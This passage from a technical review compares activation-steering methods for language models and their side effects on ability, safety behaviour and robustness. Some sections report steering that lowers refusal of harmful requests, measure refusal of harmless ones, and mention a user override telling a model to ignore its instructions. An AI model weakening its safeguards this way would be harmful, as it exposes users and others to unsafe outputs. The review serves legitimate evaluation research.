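| Budget | Non-zero settings | Survived | Share of non-zero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

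The last column is more useful to someone who hasn't picked a behaviour. With a budget of 1 point, the procedure found a usable setting in only about one in six cases.

The effects on behaviour were stable between the data used for selection and new data. Averaged over the 109 distinct non-zero settings, steering moved the probability of the matching answer by 0.125 on the selection data and by 0.124 on the new data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, and nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks.

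Part of that failure rate comes from sampling uncertainty. Suppose steering changes 8% of the answers on 1,500 questions and helps as often as it hurts. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval would still include a loss of more than one point, so the setting would fail. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget may reject harmless settings for this reason. Larger test sets would show whether steering with a loss of under one point is as rare as it looks.

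At the 3-point budget, 12 of 14 settings passed on Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 on Mistral, which had done best at 1 point. The procedure chooses the layer before using the benchmarks, so it can miss a layer where steering is slightly weaker but does less harm.

### Is the effect specific to the vector?

A push that merely confuses the model could also change its answers about behaviour. To rule this out, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

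- **Random, same length:** a random direction scaled to the length of the CAA vector.
- **Shuffled:** an average of the same activation differences, after flipping the sign of each with a probability of one half, again scaled to the same length.
- **Random, same disruption:** a random direction scaled until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector did.

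All three had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for CAA. The third comparison is the most informative because those vectors disturb unrelated text just as much but barely change the target behaviour.

CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors of equal length in 105 of the 109 settings, but exceeded that of the shuffled vectors in only 79. This is probably because shuffling leaves some of the behaviour's direction in the vector, with a random sign. The shuffled vectors' effects then average out to zero, but individual effects can be large, whether positive or negative.

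### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Settings that stayed within the budget on the protected benchmarks could still reduce other abilities. Raj tested the settings chosen with the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out its reasoning. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks. However, the test used only 64 questions, so each was worth about 1.6 points, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

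Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.6% on average. It tended to rise more when the push was larger relative to the activation (rank correlation 0.82). GSM8K losses were also correlated with the relative size of the push, but more weakly (0.57).

Mathematics may have suffered more because of the format of the tests. A multiple-choice question requires one decision, whereas a written solution requires hundreds of tokens, with steering applied at each one. If steering adds a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each token, a 200-token solution has an 18% chance of going wrong. Preserving accuracy on a few multiple-choice benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model can still reason at length.

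The effects on behaviour also carried over unevenly to free text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated replies to 24 prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, without being told which replies were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering could both increase and decrease as intended. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. No one checked the judge against human ratings, so the smaller differences may mean little.

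These averages also leave out the worst outputs. Llama 3.1 failed to finish its reply within 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 refusal prompts when steered down, and on 5 of the 24 hallucination prompts when steered up. Raj dropped these prompts, along with the matching unsteered replies, before grading. Failing to finish a reply is a serious side effect for users, and multiple-choice tests can't detect it.

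Changing the subject of the questions was less of a problem than changing their format. Raj learned sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. The vectors shifted answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among those with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept a little under half of that effect on the new one.

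### Feature steering against prompting

Many users will rely on a tool's default setting rather than search for their own. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny". It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises the values it sets for those features.

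The test used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer, which gave the judge, GPT-4o mini, text to rate for coherence and for the requested behaviour, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | No request | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
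| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but lowered accuracy by 20 points on the small model and 13 on the large one. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. However, prompting seems to have been harmless partly because it had so little effect. It raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 on the 70B model. Comparing the two at equal strength would require a more forceful prompt, a gentler setting of Auto Steer, or both.

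The averages also combine very different requests. Academic questions already elicit a professional tone, so steering towards one added little and lowered accuracy modestly. Asking for humour cut the small model's accuracy to 32%, and asking for an educational style cut it to 25%, about the level of guessing among four options. Some of these errors were replies without a properly marked answer, which were also scored as wrong.

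Combining Auto Steer with a prompt beat Auto Steer alone on all three measures for the small model, so the damage doesn't simply grow with how strongly the reply shows the behaviour. The experiment used only the recommended strength, so it doesn't show whether weaker steering would have kept most of the benefit.

### How steering one behaviour moves the others

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning do not measure changes in manner, such as a model becoming less frank when steered to be more concise. Ong and colleagues mapped these changes for 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed an average-difference vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 respectively.

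They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, from coding questions to angry complaints, and sampled four replies each time. Gemma 4 31B then rated every reply for all 67 behaviours. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the ratings against steering strength. The entry Mᵢⱼ in their cross-effect matrix is the average slope for behaviour j when they steer behaviour i. The matrix required about 128,000 replies per model.

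Between a third and a half of the off-target entries were statistically significant, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In the 4B model, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, and steering towards the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from terse replies to replies with more initiative, explanation and guidance. Many vectors meant to represent separate behaviours therefore partly push the model to elaborate or hold back. Reply length alone explained at most 19% of the effects.

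Steering one behaviour often affected another without the reverse being true. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Overlap between steering vectors can't explain why steering A affects B differently from how steering B affects A, because cosine similarity is symmetric. The explanation has to separate the direction that pushes a behaviour from the direction that shows how much of it is present. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the strength of each behaviour is the dot product of the model's activations with (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Steering either behaviour raises it by 1. Steering A also raises B by 0.5, while steering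 B lowers A by 0.5, even though the two steering vectors are perpendicular.

Experimenters sometimes check whether a new vector is safe by comparing it with the model's refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the vector's effect on refusal. Across all behaviours, the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Raj also found only a weak relationship on multiple-choice questions, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour. Similarity barely predicted the size of the effect.

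The matrix depends heavily on the model used as its judge. A second model from another company agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 prominent behaviours. The broad pattern of elaboration against terseness is credible, but individual entries are less certain.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring 128,000 replies isn't practical for every new model, so Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix without steering. From one to two thousand ordinary replies, they learned a matrix W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the layer they steer. They also trained a probe rⱼ at the later layer for each behaviour. The forecast is

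M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ,

where vᵢ is the steering vector. W estimates what the push will have become four or five layers later, and the probe estimates what the model will then express. Since the push and the probe are different vectors, the forecast for A on B can differ from that for B on A.

For behaviours left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the predicted direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These results cover only the roughly 40 behaviours per model that the probes could detect well.

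Ong and colleagues seem to overstate their case in calling side effects largely predictable. Two runs of the measurement agreed at 0.8 to 0.9, so the forecasts capture only a fraction of the predictable variation, and roughly one warning in four has the wrong sign. A simpler rule, that some behaviours change easily whatever one steers, was better at identifying the largest effects, but it requires measurements from other vectors. The forecasts are good enough to suggest which behaviours to test first, but not to replace the tests.

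With SAE features, an experimenter can also choose among thousands of ready-made directions and might avoid the messy ones. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In this study, a feature is clean if steering with it changes the output consistently across contexts and disturbs few features in a later layer.

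Duan then predicted both properties from information available before steering, including how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, which other features fire with it, and how broadly its direction affects the vocabulary scores. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama.

Crowding, meaning high similarity to neighbouring directions, was the best single predictor of disturbance in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.47. This supports the explanation that side effects come from shared directions. But in Llama the best predictor was the breadth of the effect on vocabulary scores, so the GPT-2 result does not hold for every model.

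To see whether the predictions help with choosing features, Duan used new text to compare the features ranked cleanest with those ranked messiest. In Llama, the cleaner group disturbed about a quarter fewer SAE features for the same effect on the output, but its effects were no more consistent. In GPT-2, the cleaner group disturbed fewer features and had more consistent effects. In Pythia, it was better only in consistency, and in Gemma the benefit was very small. Disturbing fewer features should help to preserve abilities, but Duan didn't test accuracy on any task.

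### Changes in safety behaviour

Unintended changes matter most when they weaken a model's safeguards. In *SteeringSafety* (ICML 2026), Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five methods based on average differences or principal components. They steered three small models to change refusal, hallucination or social bias, then measured other behaviors on 18 data sets. Their side-effect score, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change on the data sets outside the target.

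No method had the fewest side effects in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting changed most, in one case worsening by 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions to the left in one model and to the right in another. It also made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to refuse harmful requests and more biased in one set-up.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The 10-point loss on GSM8K doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the main reasoning tests here were multiple-choice and Siu and colleagues had excluded settings that changed the model's ordinary output too much.

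They hypothesise that overlapping features cause the entanglement. Their experiments measure which behaviours change together, but not which directions the behaviours share.

Averages over whole data sets can hide the most dangerous failures. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) therefore recommends testing the properties most closely related to the one being steered, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input. For example, if a model is steered to stop refusing harmless questions about medicines, researchers would test whether it still refuses harmful ones, including when a user disguises the request.

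### Limiting the damage

Many of these losses arguably come from steering settings nobody should use. *RealControlBench* (2026) defines good steering as the largest gain on the target that keeps the loss on the original task below a limit. Raj applied this rule, which at least prevents a method from ranking first if it badly damages performance on the original task.

A version of the same rule takes less compute because it uses no benchmarks. Siu and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far steering changed next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, and discarded settings where it exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. *CANS* (2026), which steers by adjusting neurons within a preservation budget, also finds that KL divergence tracks the loss of general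 ability.

Another option is to steer only when necessary. Siu and colleagues replaced the filter with CAST's gate, which steers only on prompts that resemble the target. Refusal steering was then as effective as it had been without the filter, with about as few side effects as with it. The gate failed for social bias because the test questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that it opened for both.

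Methods that train a vector can include the constraint in the loss. SPLIT, which Xu and colleagues propose, minimises

L = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊)),

where L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the answers with and without the concept. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which preserves utility. The last stops mattering once the answer with the concept leads by θ. On ten subsets of AxBench, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on both models, ahead of RePS by 0.09 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.01 on Qwen2.5 7B. Those scores rate the steered replies, so they don't show that SPLIT protects unrelated abilities.

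OPIUM (*STR*, 2026) deals with unrelated behaviour more directly. It trains the vector so that later activations match a steered model's on ordinary prompts and a safer model's on prompts where the safeguards should hold. Training on both kinds of prompt could prevent a failure like that of CLAS, where a vector trained only on examples of the target ruined general knowledge.

COAST, which Nguyen and colleagues built on their measure of damage, changes how the model applies the steering vector but not the vector itself. It keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen cosine similarity with the concept. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it looks for the one with the least damage. At equal steering success, its accuracy was up to 20% better than plain addition's, and it slowed generation by at most 4%.

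Nearly all of that advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed. The same experiments included Slerp, which rotates the activation towards the concept by the shortest route and ignores Σ. Averaged over all strengths, COAST and Slerp were within 0.4 points of each other in accuracy on all four models, and within about two points in steering success. If overlap with heavily used directions were the main source of damage, and Σ captured it well, COAST should have clearly outperformed Slerp. For now, a plain rotation appears to give most of the protection without requiring an estimate of which directions matter.

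## All families compared under one protocol

Most of the methods so far have been tested in separate studies, each with its own models, prompts, tuning and judge. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on 23 methods with an evaluation suite called SteerScope. Eight of the methods compute an intervention without training it, nine train one directly, and two use a shared network to generate one from a description. The other four are baselines: two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

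### Fifteen measures and one composite

SteerScope steers Gemma 2 2B and 9B using 500 concepts, which again come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer with the concept and one without. Because the same model wrote both, they don't have the difference in authorship that probably hurt difference-in-means in AxBench.

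One of the 15 metrics is concept expression, on the usual scale of 0 to 2. Three concern training data and transfer to other languages. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- **Text quality:** fluency, and relevance to the request.
- **Abilities:** general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics problems (MATH) and checkable instructions (IFEval).
- **Safety and reliability:** truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

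Yang and colleagues combine these eleven into a composite side effect,

D = (1/11) Σ (x₀ − x)/s,

where x₀ is the unsteered model's score on a metric, x is the steered model's score, and s is the length of the metric's scale. They reverse the sign for metrics on which a lower score is better. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 out of 2 and MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, the losses are 0.20 and 0.06. With no other change, D is 0.26/11, or about 0.02. The average can hide a severe loss. A composite of 0.12 could mean that every metric lost 12% of its range, or that two lost 66% each and the rest didn't change.

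### Why a curve says more than a point

For most methods with an adjustable coefficient, Yang and colleagues tried 14 values and plotted the composite against concept expression. Suppose method A raises concept expression by 0.8 points at a composite of 0.05, and method B raises it by 1.3 points at a composite of 0.12. These two points don't establish which method is better, because B is higher on both measures. If A reaches 1.3 only at a composite of 0.20, B is better for strong steering. If B also reaches 0.8 at a composite of 0.03, it is better for moderate steering too.

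Testing at a single coefficient can also favour one model over another. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered seven models towards using analogies. The Gemma 2 models did best at a coefficient of 1 and collapsed at higher values, while Qwen 2.5 was still improving at 2, the largest value tested. Testing only at 2 would have made the technique look useless on Gemma 2 but promising on Qwen 2.5.

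### Stronger than prompting, but at a price

On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused a larger composite side effect. The prompt was an instruction that DeepSeek wrote for each concept. Several methods did express the concept more strongly than the prompt, and someone who needs that extra strength may accept the larger side effect.

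A-PSR is the version of PSR that steers every layer. At the coefficient with the best AxBench-style score, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with a composite side effect of 0.12. On the 2B model, the gain was 1.20 points and the side effect was 0.11.

The table shows how the three AxBench ratings changed on the 9B model, for English requests and 50 concepts. Each method uses its selected coefficient.

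| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompting with a fixed sentence | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
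| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| SAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A-PSR loses only 10% of the scale on relevance and 5% on fluency. Together these losses would add about 0.014 to the composite, so most of A-PSR's 0.12 must come from the other nine metrics. This calculation is rough because the composite covers more concepts than the table, but it explains how A-PSR can beat prompting on AxBench and still do more damage, since AxBench doesn't measure most of what A-PSR harms.

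The fixed sentence tells the model it must include content related to the concept, even if the answer then makes no sense. It produced the largest concept gain in the table, but also a large loss of relevance. A prompt has no coefficient, but blunter wording can strengthen its effect, with a similar trade-off.

### Which kind of training helps

Trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than untrained ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training gives feedback about the task, whereas a direction computed from activations doesn't directly constrain the model's behavior.

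Training alone isn't enough, though. The linear probe did worse than difference-in-means on both models, as it had on AxBench. ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier, barely improved the combined score. The successful methods learn from the output that steering should produce, or from the activations of a model that is already producing it. Even these kinds of training can fail. SSV, which trains on example answers, raised the combined score by 0.36 on the 2B model but by only 0.06 on the 9B model.

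Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. To test whether any small disturbance would do this, Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions and retested, but only on the 2B model and MMLU. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, so the direction matters. They attribute the original gains to overlap between the concepts and the ability. But the scores average over many unrelated concepts, so the benefit may come from something the vectors have in common, such as a style of answering.

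### How much data each method needs

SteerScope measures sample efficiency by training each method on 6, 12, 36 or 72 labelled answers per concept and calculating what share it keeps of the gain from training on all 144. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and difference-in-means kept a relatively large share with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples.

A large share of a small gain may be less useful than a small share of a large one, so the next table gives the size of the gain on the 9B model. It is measured in the combined AxBench-style score, which also runs from 0 to 2.

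| Method | 24 labelled answers | 144 labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| RePS | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| FLAS | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The two columns come from separate tests with different requests, so the ratios between them are approximate. Prompting does not learn from the labelled answers, and its scores differ by only 0.03 between the columns, which suggests the tests are similar enough for a rough comparison.

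With 24 answers, A-PSR gained far more than difference-in-means did with 144. On this evidence, someone with little data has no reason to prefer difference-in-means, unless saving time and compute on training matters more than the result. FLAS and LoRA, by contrast, lost most of their advantage. HyperSteer may have done well partly because its network was pretrained, an advantage the other methods lack.

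Difference-in-means looks weaker on the 2B model. With 24 answers its gain was only 0.03, compared with 0.22 in the test with 144. Yang and colleagues repeated the 24-answer test with five different samples, and the gain typically varied by 0.04 for a given concept, more than the average gain. A-PSR's gain varied by 0.12 around an average of 0.63, so the lower variation of difference-in-means may simply reflect its small effect.

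### From English to four other languages

To test transfer between languages, Yang and colleagues trained every method on English answers and then gave the model matching requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured the gain in each language by subtracting the unsteered model's score, so a model's weaker Korean, for example, doesn't count against the steering method. Retention is the average gain in the four other languages divided by the gain in English.

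| Method | 2B: English | 2B: other languages | 2B: retention | 9B: English | 9B: other languages | 9B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

On the 2B model, difference-in-means lost more than half its gain outside English because steering damaged the text more. Concept expression rose by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. Most other methods showed a milder version of this pattern. FLAS was an exception on the 2B model, where its gain in concept expression fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

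The 9B results support the earlier guess that average differences can transfer between languages as well as RFM vectors do, although SteerScope doesn't compare the two. A weak method can still have high retention. The linear probe had the highest retention on the 9B model, 1.23, but its gain in the other languages was only 0.26.

GPT-4o mini judged the replies in all five languages. Yang and colleagues cite a check by AxBench's developers, in which five people each rated 30 steered replies. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between people and the judge. That check is little evidence of how well the judge rates fluency in Korean. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) covers 32 languages, but it tests whether steering can change the reply's language.

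### How far the ranking holds

To test whether the results depended on giving all eleven metrics equal weight, Yang and colleagues recomputed every composite with a million random sets of weights. When they drew weights uniformly from all possible combinations, no other method, at any coefficient, had both higher concept expression and a lower composite than prompting in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt. Reweighting can't reveal damage to an ability that none of the eleven metrics covers.

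Difference-in-means may have done poorly on the 2B model partly because the single-layer methods were fixed at layer 20. A-PSR steers every layer, and LoRA and LoReFT each change four, so the comparison between trained and untrained methods is also partly a comparison between changing many layers and changing one.

Yang and colleagues selected each method's coefficient on the evaluation requests themselves, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. This choice affects the A-PSR figures at a single point, but not the main result, which covers every coefficient tested. As in AxBench, steering was given many more tries than prompting, but here each coefficient had to be used for all the concepts, which probably worsened steering's results.

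**Models.** Both models are small and date from 2024. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compared steering with prompting on newer models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering gave stronger control on safety and on stating the answer plainly, perhaps because a plain answer conflicts with these models' default format. The study also found that steering only the first few tokens of a reply, which SteerScope doesn't test, often preserved accuracy better than steering all of them.

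The result can also depend on the target. Heyman and Vandeputte tested A-PSR and prompting on undesirable traits. The two methods scored within about a point of each other on both Llama models at equal coherence, but on Qwen2.5 7B A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 and prompting 71.6. These tests didn't cover other abilities, so they don't contradict SteerScope. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, prompting was the strongest method on all seven models.

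**Missing methods.** SteerScope neither tests RFM nor lists it in its longer catalogue of methods. It lists CLAS but doesn't test it. The linear probe's low score is a poor guide to how RFM would have scored, since RFM beat linear regression by a wide margin on the 512-concept benchmark.

The comparison also treats prompting and steering as alternatives, although one can use both. When Heyman and Vandeputte added single-layer PSR to a prompt, compliance with formatting rules rose on all four models they tested, including from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3 mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

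### Failures across 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They studied three techniques that differ from the contrastive vectors in most of the other comparisons:

- **DoLa** compares the final layer's token probabilities with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen, in the hope of getting more factual answers.
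- **Function vectors** add up the average outputs of selected attention heads, recorded while the model reads prompts with ten worked examples of a task.
- **Task vectors** replace an activation with one recorded from a prompt with five worked examples.

The original DoLa paper reported results only on the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed an improvement on that family, from 26% to 32% accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, and found a smaller one on Pythia. Of the other eight models, five didn't change and three got worse by 2 to 5 points. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In these models, however, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an earlier layer gave little useful contrast.

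Function and task vectors are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, without any examples in the prompt. The baseline is the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over layers, attention heads and strengths raised this share to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations after a search over layers. Both search results are best cases, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the setting with the highest test score.

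The models' size, number of attention heads and other design choices did not clearly explain the results, although task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training after pretraining tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors, so a result on one version of a model may not carry over to another version of the same model.

### Fixed settings under changed conditions

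An experimenter can retune a vector for every test, but a company that deploys one usually can't. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore fixed one coefficient per method and model and then changed the conditions. They tested CAA, two methods based on principal components, and a probe direction on multiple-choice questions. A method has to pass three gates:

- **Control:** the target answer's average probability must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must rise by at least five points, and the results must be stable.
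- **Utility:** average accuracy on four ability benchmarks may fall by no more than two points.
- **Robustness:** in the worst of the changed conditions, the target answer's probability must stay at or above 80% of its original value.

The changes include labelling the options with numbers instead of letters, giving the model a role or a conflicting rule, translating the question into Chinese, and building the vector from a tenth of the data. The harshest change is encoding the question in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

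Only refusal was tested under every condition, with CAA and the probe on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control gate. On every model, CAA passed the utility gate and the probe failed it. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

These verdicts are harsher than the data justify. With Base64, the target answer's probability fell to about 0.5 in every case, which is what guessing between two options would give. The models probably couldn't read the question, with or without steering. A vector that passes the control gate starts at 0.70 or more, so a fall to 0.5 leaves at most 71% of that and fails the robustness gate. CAA on Gemma passed the robustness gate only because it started at 0.58.

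The robustness gate can also be too lenient. On Qwen2.5 7B, CAA raised the probability of refusal from 0.62 to 0.66. If the vector stopped working and the probability returned to 0.62, that would still be 94% of the steered value, and the vector would pass. Comparing the steered and unsteered models under each condition, as SteerScope does for each language, would avoid both problems.

The milder changes are more informative, although the same caution about the ratio applies. For CAA, the probability of refusal stayed between 92% and 115% of its original value when the experimenters assigned a role or relabelled the options, between 85% and 103% in Chinese, and between 82% and 100% with the conflicting rule. A tenth of the data gave almost the same result as all of it. On this evidence, CAA is much less fragile than the gates suggest.

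The benchmark also shows why testing a method at a single coefficient can be misleading. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the two methods based on principal components lowered scores by 14 to 20 points on three of the four ability benchmarks. But Ding and colleagues chose the coefficients for control alone, using 20 for these methods and 1 for CAA. A smaller coefficient might have avoided much of the drop. They acknowledge that testing at one coefficient doesn't capture the full trade-off.

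### Where the three studies agree

All three studies found that a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. In SteerScope, difference-in-means lost 54% of its gain on one Gemma model and 12% on the other when applied to other languages. CAA raised the probability of refusal by 0.12 on Llama 2 7B Chat and by only 0.04 on Qwen2.5 7B. Da Silva and colleagues found the same kind of variation with entirely different techniques, so it probably isn't specific to methods based on average differences.

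SteerScope and FaithSteer-BENCH also found that how much steering harms other abilities depends heavily on the method. *Steering off Course* didn't measure this harm. Steering often failed to match prompting in both SteerScope and *Steering off Course*, but this agreement is more limited because the two papers tested different kinds of prompts. SteerScope used written instructions, while *Steering off Course* used worked examples.

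FaithSteer-BENCH has no prompting baseline, so it can't show whether instructions would have survived the same changes better than vectors did. They might not have. In the earlier test with Gemma 3 12B, when a user told the model to ignore its instructions, the system prompt lost more of its effect than the trained vector did.
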